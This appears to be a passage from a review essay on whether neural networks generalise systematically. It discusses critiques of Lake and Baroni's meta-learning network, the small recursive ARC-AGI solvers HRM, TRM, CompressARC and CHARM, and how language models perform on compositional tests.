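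Some of the other errors in episode 133 are more excusable, because its grammar allows two readings of an instruction such as "red before green twice". "Twice" could apply to "green" or to the whole of "red before green". Lake and Baroni settle such cases by applying whichever rule comes first in the grammar's list, which the network never sees. Woydt and colleagues answer that a study example with "thrice" in the same position should at least favour the intended reading. The network's wrong answers followed neither reading consistently.

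They distinguish systematic errors, which follow from a mistaken assumption that the network applies everywhere, from non-systematic errors, which are erratic slips with no such explanation. They consider the second kind much worse. Reading "twice" as "thrice" is therefore the milder fault if the network does it consistently. Queries they wrote for another episode give a better example of the worse fault. The network usually grouped the words differently from the grammar, but for some choices of colour it grouped them in yet another way. In the grammar, colour does not affect how words are grouped, so this inconsistency comes close to a gap in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.

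### Small changes to a test the network had passed

Goodale and Mascarenhas provide stronger evidence of failures inside the boundary, because the version they tested had never trained on deliberate errors. They kept the language and study examples of the human experiment, generated 100 new queries with Lake and Baroni's code, and ran each query with every possible assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 25 under none, and 24 under only some. These 24 are perhaps the most troubling for systematicity, since the network could evidently solve the problem but failed when the words were assigned to different colours.

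They examined one such query in detail, which in the words used earlier could be "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". "Kiki" swaps its two sides, so the answer starts with "zup fep", which is three yellow circles, and continues with "dax blicket zup", which is red, yellow, red. The network gave the right answer for only 46% of the assignments. In another 24%, it applied "blicket" last, as if that function could take everything to its right. This is a possible reading, although "blicket" takes only single words in all the study examples. The other 30% of answers did not fit any reading.

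Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the order of the study examples might be responsible. Shuffling the examples raised the share of correct answers to 64% and reduced the share that fit no reading to 14%. This is the fairer test, because the examples were also shuffled in training. But the order of the examples has nothing to do with their meaning, so Goodale and Mascarenhas saw the improvement as another sign of fragility.

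Accuracy also depended on the colour of the isolated word, the one that occurs only by itself in the study examples:

| Colour of the isolated word | Correct, fixed order | Correct, shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 56.1% | 59.7% |
| Green | 62.1% | 73.5% |
| Pink | 38.5% | 67.4% |
| Purple | 50.3% | 69.0% |
| Red | 53.8% | 75.8% |
| Yellow | 16.1% | 41.4% |

A classical rule with variables would treat all six colours alike. The network was trained on 100,000 episodes with random assignments of words to colours, yet it did much worse with yellow. The standard error of each figure is below two percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

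Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that the network had succeeded on a nearly identical query, "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". All three colour words in that query are the same, so the answer is six yellow circles whichever function comes first, and a network could get it right while misunderstanding the order. A better comparison is "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep", where the order does matter. That query was also in the original test, and the network they tested had reportedly passed all of that test. It could therefore apply the three functions in the right order to one set of colour words but often failed to do so with another.

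Results on the 100 queries suggest that the original test of ten overstated the network's ability. The 100 queries are probably harder than the validation queries, because the isolated word appears only once in the study examples. This may be why the network did so much worse on them than its validation scores suggested it would. Ten queries were in any case too few to establish that a network is "perfectly systematic", even within one language.

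### Whether people would do better

Nobody has given these new queries to people. People made mistakes on the original ones too, and some would no doubt get "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep" wrong. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not fail in the same way as the network. They would be especially surprised to find people who could learn to repeat something three or five times but not four. This prediction is very plausible, and an experiment with a few dozen participants could test it.

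Goodale and Mascarenhas reject a possible defence of the network, that it need only be as systematic as people are in practice. They distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. Someone who has had a bad experience with a man called Bill may respond oddly to a sentence about Bill and still understand its grammar. People's slips are therefore compatible with a systematic underlying ability. But the version of the network trained only on correct answers was supposed to represent competence, and it failed.

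This reply seems right as far as Fodor and Pylyshyn are concerned. If people made the same mistakes, "human-like" would be a fair description of the network, but its ability to follow the rules would still depend on labels that shouldn't matter. For AGI, reliability matters more than resemblance to people. A system that is usually right can be very useful, but when its failures depend on something as irrelevant as the colour yellow, its success on one set of cases is a poor guide to how it will do on the next.

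Woydt and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the network answering in a single attempt. It has no step for checking a guessed rule against the study examples. In episode 133, such a check would have exposed the mistake, because the guessed rule required nine circles and the example had six. They argue that a network should be able to propose rules, check them and correct them before answering. They doubt that training on single attempts will ever produce this ability, and they regard language models trained by trial and error to reason at length as an important advance towards it.

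## Small networks that solve abstract puzzles

Woydt and colleagues wanted networks that check and correct themselves before answering. Since 2025 several small networks have done something similar, drafting an answer and then revising it many times. They also face a harder test than Lake and Baroni's network did. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI benchmarks has its own rule, so a designer can't prepare practice episodes from the same template as the test. If a small network can solve such puzzles, perhaps nobody needs to anticipate every kind of rule. Whether the results support this idea depends on how the network learns a new rule.

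### The puzzles

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new test grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) set out the format in *ARC Prize 2025*. A puzzle has at least two example pairs and typically three. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts at each test grid, and an attempt counts only if the grid's size and every cell's colour are correct.

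Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, work through a puzzle that they call "Color the Boxes". The input is an empty black grid except for two horizontal and two vertical light-blue lines, which divide it into nine boxes. The lines are in different places in each example. A person might solve it like this:

1. The light-blue lines are the same in the output as in the input, so copy them.
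2. The four corner boxes are always black, so leave them alone.
3. The middle box is always magenta.
4. The box above the middle is red, the one below is blue, the one on the right is green and the one on the left is yellow.
5. Fill in the boxes of the test grid accordingly, whatever their sizes.

In another puzzle, the solver must extend a green line until it meets a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall. In a third, the solver must shrink a large object and give it the colour of some scattered dots. The puzzles use ideas that children typically have before the age of four, such as objects, directions and small numbers. Only the combination is new, so the puzzles test something like systematicity with concepts in place of words.

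Two people tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the original version from 2019, and scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025 with the same format and more complex rules. Between two and ten people without special training tried each of its puzzles, and at least two of them solved it. Every puzzle is therefore solvable, but an ordinary person might not solve them all. Both versions have hidden sets for official scores and a public evaluation set, which contains 400 puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 120 in ARC-AGI-2. The scores below are for the public sets unless otherwise noted.

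### A draft and a scratchpad

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million parameters in two small networks, one that updates often and one that updates rarely, which are meant to resemble fast and slow processing in the brain. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which keeps HRM's repeated revision of its answer but removes most of the rest of the design. TRM is a single network with two layers and 7 million parameters.

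TRM works with the question x, a draft answer y and a scratch state z. All three are arrays of numbers. One can turn y into a grid at any time, whereas z is working memory and doesn't have to look like an answer. The procedure is:

1. Start with the question x and fixed initial values for y and z.
2. Update the scratch state six times: z ← f(x, y, z).
3. Update the draft once: y ← f(y, z).
4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 three times in total, which completes one round.
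5. Start the next round with the current y and z, and stop after 16 rounds.

The same network f makes both kinds of update. Its input includes the question x only when it is updating z, and this difference is enough to determine which update the network makes. Each round applies the network 21 times, so a full answer of 16 rounds takes 336 applications. This repetition lets two layers carry out a long computation.

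In training, the computer compares the draft with the correct grid after every round and adjusts the parameters. The network therefore learns to improve poor drafts as well as good ones. It also learns to estimate whether its draft is already right, so training can move on to another puzzle early.

HRM's training adjusted the parameters using only the last two of every six network applications. Its developers justified the shortcut with a theorem about processes that settle to a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM stops long before it is likely to settle, and had TRM learn from all seven applications in the last pass of each round. Restoring the shortcut reduces TRM's accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles from 87.4% to 56.5%. Using two separate networks reduces it to 82.4%, and using four layers with fewer repetitions to 79.5%. Surprisingly, a larger network does worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau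 suspects that larger networks memorise the small training set, but has no theory to support this.

| Test | Ordinary network, 27 million parameters | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 0.0% | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Maze-Hard | 0.0% | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21.0% | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.8% |

For Sudoku, TRM was trained on 1,000 puzzles, each in 1,000 shuffled versions, and tested on about 423,000 others. For mazes, the task was to mark the shortest path through a 30 by 30 grid, and every path was more than 110 steps long. These are impressive results for so little data, but they come from separately trained networks with different designs, each with one skill. The version that got 87.4% on Sudoku has no attention mechanism and scored 0% on mazes, while the version with attention got only 74.7% on Sudoku.

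TRM attracted attention partly because it beat much larger language models, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. By the end of 2025, a system built on Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken it, reaching 54% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Chollet and colleagues. The comparison was uneven because a language model is given a puzzle's examples in its prompt, whereas TRM has trained on them.

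### The puzzle's identifier

HRM and TRM receive one input grid at a time, never a whole puzzle, along with an identifier that marks which puzzle the grid belongs to. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmarks, gives the clearest account of these inputs in its August 2025 analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. For each identifier, the system stores a list of 512 numbers, which training adjusts along with the other parameters.

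For "Color the Boxes", the process goes roughly as follows:

1. The network receives the input grid of the first example and the puzzle's list of numbers, and produces an output grid.
2. The computer compares this with the example's real output, then adjusts both the network and the list.
3. The other examples go through the same process with the same list, over and over, until the list tells the network which rule to apply.
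4. For the test, the network receives the test grid and the list, and applies the rule.

Without the third step, the list for a test puzzle would be arbitrary and the network would have no information about the rule, so the training data must include the test puzzles' example pairs. This is fair because the correct outputs for the test grids are left out. But it means that HRM and TRM can't attempt a new puzzle until they have trained on its example pairs.

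The identifier also indicates how the puzzle has been altered. ARC-AGI has few puzzles, so training uses up to 1,000 versions of each, with the grids rotated or reflected and the colours swapped. If "Color the Boxes" is rotated a quarter turn clockwise, the red box is on the right, where the green one used to be. This changes the rule, but the change can't be determined from a grid of light-blue lines alone. Each version therefore has its own identifier and its own list.

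Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, counted about 876,000 of these lists for ARC-AGI-1. At 512 numbers each, they add up to some 448 million parameters, which are not included in the usual figure of 7 million for TRM. A single answer needs only one list, so TRM is still a small network in operation, but what it has learned about particular puzzles takes up far more space than the network itself.

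This arrangement is almost the reverse of Lake and Baroni's, in which the examples are in the input and the weights stay fixed. TRM has no examples in its input and must change its weights to learn a rule. Woydt and colleagues wanted a guessed rule to be checked against the examples. TRM can revise an answer 16 times, but this check can happen only during training because the examples aren't in its input.

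HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had tried putting the other examples in the input. This worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but identifiers worked significantly better on the small ARC-AGI set. HRM may therefore depend on identifiers more because data is scarce than because small networks cannot learn from examples in their input.

### Where the scores come from

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) took a public copy of the trained TRM and removed or replaced one part of the procedure at a time. Normally, TRM answers 1,000 altered versions of a test grid. The computer then reverses the alterations and picks the most common answer. Roye-Azar and colleagues counted only this top answer, without a second attempt.

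| Condition | Correct, out of 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Normal procedure, 1,000 votes | 40.00% |
| One unaltered grid, no voting | 29.25% |
| Neutral identifier, 1,000 votes | 0.00% |
| Random wrong identifier, 1,000 votes | 0.00% |
| Stopped after the first recursion step, 1,000 votes | 38.25% |
| Stopped after the fourth recursion step, 1,000 votes | 40.50% |

Voting accounts for 43 puzzles, more than a quarter of the normal score. A solver that knew the rule would give the same answer whichever way up the grid was, so voting compensates for a weakness. Lake and Baroni's network had a similar fault, because its success depended on which word was paired with which colour. Voting hides such inconsistencies but doesn't remove them. Still, 29.25% from one pass is a good score for a network of this size.

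The two zeros follow from the experiment's design. A person who saw only the test grid of "Color the Boxes", without the examples, would have no reason to paint any box red. The network can access what the examples showed only through the identifier, so removing the identifier removes the examples too. The experiment does show that the identifier is essential and that the grid alone gives the network too little information. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that TRM works like a "neural hash map", in which the identifier retrieves a stored program for the network to run. They didn't look inside the network to confirm this, and they tested only one copy of TRM.

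The last two rows concern the repeated revision that gives TRM its name. TRM reached nearly all of its final accuracy after the first step, and continuing to six steps brought no further improvement. The 38.25% score still relied on voting, so it isn't the accuracy of a single attempt. ARC Prize had found much the same in HRM. Training with up to 16 rounds of revision raised the accuracy of a one-round answer by more than 15 percentage points, while extra rounds at test time mattered less. On these puzzles, revision seems to help mainly by improving how the network is trained.

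Repetition matters much more for Sudoku and mazes than for ARC-AGI-1. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, trained an ordinary network without repetition for comparison. It scored 18.3% on Sudoku against TRM's 87.4%, and 8.0% on mazes against 80.0%, but 33.5% on ARC-AGI-1 against 44.6%. A plausible explanation is that the rules of Sudoku never change and the hard part is working out their consequences, which takes many small corrections. In ARC-AGI the hard part is finding the rule, and whether TRM finds it is settled in training, before it starts to revise its answer.

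ARC Prize also ran HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The developers had reported 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set. A nine-point drop is fairly large, but a network merely fitted to the public puzzles would have done far worse, so HRM's ability on ARC-AGI-1 is real. The two-speed design contributed little to it, since an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained the same way, came within about five points. Running two rounds instead of one added 13 points.

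ARC Prize's most revealing test was to train HRM on fewer puzzles. HRM had originally trained on examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 in the evaluation set. When ARC Prize trained it on those 400 alone, it still scored 31%, so about three quarters of its original score didn't depend on seeing puzzles outside the evaluation set. ARC Prize concluded that HRM mostly learns each test puzzle from that puzzle's own examples, and compared it to a system that learns only in this way.

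### A new network for every puzzle

That system is CompressARC, by Liao and Gu. It has 76,000 parameters, about one-ninetieth as many as TRM's network. For each puzzle, it trains a new network from random parameters for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone, then answers.

CompressARC relies on the principle of minimum description length, a mathematical version of Occam's razor. Many computer programs could print every grid of a puzzle, with anything at all in place of the missing answer. A program that states the rule once and then gives the positions of the lines in each grid is much shorter than one that lists the colour of each cell. The shortest way for this program to fill in the missing grid is to apply the same rule again, so the shortest program will probably print the right answer.

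Searching through all possible programs would take far too long. Liao and Gu consider only programs of one form, in which a neural network turns an array of random numbers z into the grids and a list of corrections repairs its mistakes. The length of such a program is approximately

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(predicted grids, known grids)

Training adjusts the mean μ and spread Σ of N(μ, Σ), the bell-shaped distribution from which z is drawn. The first term measures how far this distribution is from standard random noise, N(0, I), and therefore how much space is needed to store information about this puzzle in z. The second term measures the length of the corrections, which shrinks as the network gives higher probability to the right colours. Neither term includes the missing answer, so the network can fill it in freely. The formula also leaves out the length of the network's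 weights, on the assumption that the other parts make up most of the program. Ordinary training can reduce L gradually, which replaces the impossible search.

Liao and Gu followed this process on "Color the Boxes". After 50 training steps the network copied the light-blue lines into its answer. After 150 it gave neighbouring cells similar colours, and after 200 the patches of colour stopped at the lines and the corners were black. By step 350 the outer boxes had the right colours, with only a hint of magenta in the middle, and by step 1,500 the answer had stopped improving. By then, 14 of the 18 parts of z held no information. The other four included the positions of the lines and a table that matched four directions with four colours, which is close to how a person would state the rule. But Liao and Gu call this a lucky run. In some repetitions one of the necessary parts also lost its information,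 and the network then usually failed.

CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and, according to Chollet and colleagues, 4% of ARC-AGI-2. A standard image-processing network trained on the same few examples solved 0.75%. CompressARC trains on one puzzle, but it starts with a good deal of human knowledge about such puzzles, which may explain much of the difference. Its designers built it so that rotating a grid or swapping its colours makes no difference unless the puzzle requires it to, and gave it ready-made operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. They also used the public training puzzles to improve this design.

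Liao and Gu present CompressARC as evidence for a possible alternative route to AGI. Their comparison table gives a reason for caution. It includes a program with no neural network that scored 40% on private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by brute-force search through rules, and few people would call that program a step towards general intelligence. CompressARC is more interesting than its score suggests because it shows that a network can sometimes extract what looks like an explicit rule from a few examples without prior training. However, it takes 20 minutes per puzzle and retains nothing that might help with the next one.

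ARC Prize guessed that HRM would score about the same as CompressARC if it were trained on each puzzle separately, but did not have time to test this. If the guess is right, some of the difference between 20% and 31% comes from the network applying what it learns from some of the 400 evaluation puzzles to others.

### Simpler and stronger versions

Several studies from 2026 show that TRM's design was less essential than it seemed. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared one shared network with two separate ones, at equal size, and found that neither was better across the board. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, did away with the separate draft and scratchpad. Jolicoeur-Martineau had tried this and saw Sudoku accuracy fall from 87.4% to 71.9%. Glass and colleagues made it work with a single state s and one update rule:

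s ← (1 − a) · s + a · f(s, x)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state is replaced by the network's new output, and it varies across parts of the state. Parts with a high a change immediately and serve as a scratchpad, while the answer comes only from parts with a low a, which change slowly. This version scored 92.1% on Sudoku, 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

Glass and colleagues also found a mistake in TRM's maze training. A maze can have several shortest paths, and the program that made the mazes always chose among them in the same way. Rotating a maze together with its path can break that pattern, so the network was trained on some answers that would count as wrong in the test. Training with the correct paths raised TRM's accuracy from the published 85.3% to 94.5%, which suggests that part of the network's apparent limit came from its training data.

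The largest improvement came from data. Zhao and colleagues built CHARM, which has a TRM-like network of 14 million parameters. They replaced the huge table of lists with a compact one that stores separate numbers for the puzzle, the rotation and the colour swap, and a formula combines them. A short extra list for each identifier stores whatever the combination misses. They also trained the network on synthetic examples. Each training puzzle has a computer program that generates new pairs of grids following the same rule. The results table gives the percentage of evaluation puzzles solved within two attempts.

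| | No synthetic examples | Synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, full table of lists | 60.0% | 78.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1, compact table | 64.9% | 80.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2, full table of lists | 15.4% | 28.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2, compact table | 18.6% | 37.2% |

The compact table has about a fifteenth as many parameters as the full one, yet the network scored higher with it. The full table has a separate list for every identifier, so what the network learns about one rotated copy of a puzzle isn't available for the next copy. The compact table makes it available by reusing the same parts. The designers built in this systematicity, but it wasn't quite enough by itself. In an experiment on the training puzzles, the full table could solve 19 puzzles that no purely combinatorial version could, which is why the compact table also includes the short extra lists.

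With longer training, CHARM reached 84.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 46.7% on ARC-AGI-2, nearly six times TRM's score on the latter. These are public puzzles, and CHARM may well do worse on the hidden ones, as HRM did. Even so, the gains weaken one of ARC Prize's conclusions. The synthetic examples illustrate the rules of the training puzzles, while the test puzzles have other rules, so a gain of almost 19 points on ARC-AGI-2 must come from something that carries over between puzzles. ARC Prize saw little such transfer in HRM, perhaps because HRM had only a few original examples of each rule. However, someone had to supply a working program for each of 1,000 rules, so the training again depends on people who know what kind of problem is coming.

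### How far a learned rule carries

A network that has learned something general about puzzles should be able to learn a new one without full retraining. Zhao and colleagues report that CHARM can adapt to an unseen puzzle by learning only 512 new numbers while its shared weights stay fixed. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) describes a similar experiment with VARC, a network that treats the puzzles as images. VARC solved more than 13% of ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles at the first attempt after adjusting only the list of numbers for each new puzzle, which makes up less than 0.01% of its weights.

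This is the closest these networks come to learning a new task in the ordinary sense. The network already has a repertoire of operations, and a few examples are enough to find the setting that produces the right one. But 13% is a small share, and the study's explanation for these successes is that some test puzzles may resemble the training puzzles. It concludes that such networks mainly "interpolate" between the functions they have practised, and that they may fail on even simple puzzles outside that range. Lake and Baroni's network had the same kind of limit.

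ARC-AGI is poorly suited to finding where generalisation stops, because nobody can say exactly how much each test puzzle differs from the training puzzles. Shakhvalieva and colleagues therefore devised an arithmetic task in which they could control this difference. The network sees the numbers in a calculation and the result, and must find the missing operations. Given 2, 3 and 4 with the result 20, for example, it should answer "add, then multiply". In training, the results lay between 0 and 101. TRM solved 98.8% of new problems with results in this range, but only 36.2% of those with results between 102 and 201. Addition and multiplication work the same way above 101, so what TRM had learned was tied to the range of results used in training.

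Better training considerably improved performance outside the range. Shakhvalieva and colleagues' own network, with 13.6 million parameters, scored 96.3% inside the range and 71.2% outside it. When they changed how much of the repeated computation the training took into account, another setting produced the best score inside the range, 99.6%, but only 17.9% outside it. Someone choosing between the two networks by their scores inside the range would therefore have picked the one that had learned less about arithmetic.

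## Whether the ability reaches large general models

None of the networks described so far is general, so they could bring AGI closer only through larger systems. This could happen in three ways. Developers of large models could adopt a small network's design or training method. They could fix a weakness that a test of small networks had exposed. Or a small network's success could show that an ability is learnable, and larger networks might then acquire it by other means.

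### Adopting the methods

Lake and Baroni proposed alternating a large language model's ordinary training with MLC episodes, but nobody seems to have published results from trying this. Companies disclose little about how they train frontier models, so one may have tried it privately.

The closest follow-ups used small networks. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025) kept the idea of practising on an endless supply of random grammars but had the network do less at a time. Their system, MIRAGE, contains a transformer with 1.19 million parameters. It interprets a SCAN command as follows:

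1. The transformer receives the rules of the grammar, the order in which they apply, and the command.
2. It marks the most deeply nested phrases and the rule that applies to each.
3. A conventional program replaces each marked phrase with a placeholder, which makes the command simpler.
4. The transformer receives the simpler command, and the process repeats until nothing is left to analyse.
5. The program puts the stored phrases back in place of the placeholders.

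The transformer was trained only on expressions up to two levels deep, but it can handle deeper ones when applied repeatedly. MIRAGE got 99.35% on SCAN's length test, where MLC had failed on every command. Noviello and colleagues could not train a transformer to do the whole analysis in one pass.

However, MIRAGE needs a correct grammar, which a separate component can extract from examples. When the researchers introduced small errors in the number of words each rule takes, accuracy on SCAN fell from 99.59% to 0.065%, so much of the system's success comes from the rules it receives. Noviello and colleagues plan to attach MIRAGE to large language models, which would be a form of adoption, but they have tested it only on SCAN.

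Large models may not need special episodes if ordinary text already provides similar practice. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (Lee, Lampinen and colleagues, 2025) explores this possibility with arithmetic. Each sequence of exercises has two hidden numbers, a and b. In the simple exercises, the model must compute aˣ or bˣ, and in the combined exercise it must compute b raised to the power aˣ. Every answer is the remainder after division by 59. If a is 2, b is 6 and x is 3, then aˣ is 8, and the combined answer is the remainder of 6⁸ (1,679,616), which is 4.

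Some networks trained on sequences that showed both simple exercises and then the combined one. Others trained on the same kinds of exercise, but never saw simple and combined ones in the same sequence. Given a new pair of numbers, the first group usually answered the combined exercise correctly after seeing only the simple ones. The second group needed combined examples and still made more errors. When the simple exercises came from the wrong pair of numbers, networks that had practised on only a few combined examples per sequence failed, which suggests that they had been building the answer from its parts.

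Lee and colleagues compare these sequences to essays and mathematical texts, which often introduce ideas separately before combining them. If the comparison holds, a language model gets something like MLC practice from its ordinary training data. But they trained their networks only on arithmetic, so the claim about language models remains a conjecture.

TRM's repeated revision also has a counterpart in large models. Chollet and colleagues group it with other "refinement loops", including the long chains of reasoning that some language models write before answering. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, while a version called Deep Think wrote 138,000. But these models revise their answers in words, whereas TRM revises arrays of numbers. OpenAI also released o1, which reasons at length, in 2024, before HRM or TRM appeared. The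 similarity is therefore not evidence that frontier developers borrowed the idea from small networks, though some may since have experimented with TRM's kind of recursion.

### Language models on tests made for small networks

In 2023 Lake and Baroni gave their word task to GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models. The prompt contained the 14 study examples, with colour names in place of circles. They repeated each test ten times with different assignments of words to colours.

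| How GPT-4 received the task | Correct |
|---|---|
| All ten queries together, everything sorted from short to long | 58.0% |
| One query at a time, sorted examples | 39.0% |
| All ten queries together, random order | 14.0% |
| Best result with five practice episodes in the prompt | 33.0% |

GPT-4 scored 58.0% when the queries were sorted by the length of their answers, compared with 80.7% for people and averages of 92.9% to 96.8% for different versions of the MLC networks. Comparing GPT-4 with people is fairer than comparing it with the networks because, as Goodale and Mascarenhas point out, the participants had no MLC training either. The sorted condition is the closest to theirs because they saw the functions one at a time. But the sorting gives GPT-4 a hint, so 58.0% is a generous estimate of its ability.

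The drop to 14.0% is more revealing, because the order of the examples doesn't affect what the words mean. Order also affected the MLC network, though much less. The practice episodes didn't help GPT-4, but this is weak evidence against Lake and Baroni's training proposal, since putting five episodes in a prompt is very different from training a network's weights on 100,000.

Nobody appears to have published results on this task for a language model from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use the task to study people. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes an experiment with eight new grammars, but they were chosen because every one of a set of trained networks had answered all their queries correctly, so they can't show how often networks succeed. Testing a current frontier model on the original queries would take little effort, and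 a low score would be surprising.

The closest thing to a more recent test is *Compositional-ARC*, which applies MLC to grid puzzles. In one episode, objects of a certain shape might turn clockwise, those of a certain colour move one cell to the right, and those that share the grid with a particular neighbour grow to the left. The solver sees 12 examples, two for each rule alone and two for each pair of rules together. It must then transform an object to which all three rules apply. In an easier version, the solver sees three examples of the full combination.

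| Model | Full combination shown | Only parts and pairs shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.28% | 0.99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08% | 2.66% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 64.04% | 0.53% |
| Language model trained on ARC puzzles, 8 billion parameters | 95.71% | 0.70% |
| The same, after further training on the study examples | – | 78.20% |
| MLC network, 5.7 million parameters | 99.92% | 78.26% |

The o3-mini results are the most informative. The model could often read the grids and copy a combined transformation it had seen, but it almost never worked out the combination from its parts. In over 30% of its errors, it applied only one of the three rules. A general-purpose model therefore failed to generalise systematically on puzzles where a network with a tiny fraction of its parameters succeeded.

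However, the MLC network had trained on about 83,000 episodes in exactly this format, unlike the general-purpose models. The test puzzles required combinations of transformations absent from its training, and it averaged 86.73% across four different splits of the data, so it had not memorised the answers. But its designers had again anticipated the kind of problem it would be tested on.

The model with 8 billion parameters went from 0.70% to 78.20% once it could adjust its weights to the study examples, so its low initial score did not come from an inability to learn such combinations. The results describe early 2025, and all these language models are now well behind the frontier of late 2026.

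### Learning to combine from varied data

Early attempts to improve systematic generalisation by making models larger were discouraging. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues in which language models translated sentences into formal representations, as in COGS. After further training on the task, larger models generally did no better than smaller ones, and some did worse. Larger models made better use of examples in a prompt, but smaller models with further training still beat them.

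Redhardt, Akram and Schug found a more encouraging pattern in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025). They wanted to know whether the simplest kind of neural network could learn to combine parts if it had enough data and enough units. Their artificial tasks consist of modules, each of which is a table of weights. A task selects a few modules and adds them together to make a small network, which turns a list of numbers x into an output:

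f(x) = Ω · ReLU(Σ zₖ Θₖ x)

Here Θₖ is a module and zₖ is its strength in the task. The sum includes only the selected modules. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final step that all tasks share. The learner receives x and a description of the task and must produce f(x). It trains on some combinations of modules and is tested on others.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of modules. With up to three modules per task, 16 modules allow 696 combinations and 32 allow 5,488. A network that memorised every combination would need to grow just as fast. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can instead approximate all the tasks with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The systematic solution therefore needs far fewer units for large collections of tasks, although the proof doesn't guarantee that training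 will find it.

In their experiments it usually did. Generalisation improved as the learner met more tasks, and the number of training tasks it needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks also did better when they had enough data. With 16 modules and three per task, the network scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on new combinations, where 1 is perfect, for six ways of describing the task, including an instruction in words and a set of examples. When the description consisted of examples, the researchers could use a simple linear formula to identify the modules from the network's internal signals but not from the examples themselves, so the network had evidently worked out the modules.

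The training data had to include every module, and no group of modules could appear only in isolation from the rest. SCAN's "add jump" test breaks the second condition, which is one simple explanation for the 2018 failure and for why shuffling the words' meanings fixed it.

Variety in the training data seems to matter more than the amount of data or the size of the network. *COGITAO* (2025) found that networks trained on 100,000 examples each did not get noticeably better at new combinations in visual puzzles as they grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of image data separately from its diversity. They found that generalisation depended on how many concepts and combinations the images covered, and that more data without more diversity was not enough. Two widely used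 image models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) found that the amount of data needed depended mainly on the structure of the task, and little on the size or design of the network.

Networks could still succeed in these experiments without combining operations. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) point out that a new sequence of operations may have the same effect as an old one. Suppose that "filter" keeps only the vowels of a string, "mode" returns its most common letter, and "sort" puts its letters in alphabetical order. Applying all three to "banana" gives "a" in any order, so a network trained on one order can get another right.

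Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of up to six such operations. "Direct" models learned to give only the final answer, while "step-by-step" models also learned to write the result of each operation. The researchers controlled how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. On a set of text operations, direct models got 4% right when none did and 70% when all did. On another set, where each operation was a random substitution of letters and no two sequences were equivalent, direct models scored zero even with two operations.

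Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on both sets when training and test sequences had the same length and each operation occurred about equally often in every position. Their accuracy fell as the operations' positions in the test differed more from those in training. Writing out the steps turns one unfamiliar combination into several familiar operations, but the network must still recognise each operation in the position where it occurs.

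Redhardt and colleagues' networks also answered directly, but they succeeded while Pruthi and colleagues' direct models scored zero. This is probably because Redhardt and colleagues' modules add together, whereas each of Pruthi and colleagues' operations works on the output of the one before. A network with a fixed number of layers has to fit that whole chain into one pass. Frontier models that reason at length can spread the chain over many passes, which is probably one reason they do so much better than GPT-4 did in 2023.

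Pruthi and colleagues found the same shortcut in a larger model. They trained Llama 3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict the output of computer programs. Its accuracy rose considerably when the training data included other programs for the same function, but it improved only minimally on functions missing from the training data. There were a few exceptions among the missing functions, and real programs differ in too many ways for the experiment to isolate a single cause. Still, a high score on "new" programs may partly reflect familiar functions written in a different way.

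### ARC-AGI-2 and the question of knowledge

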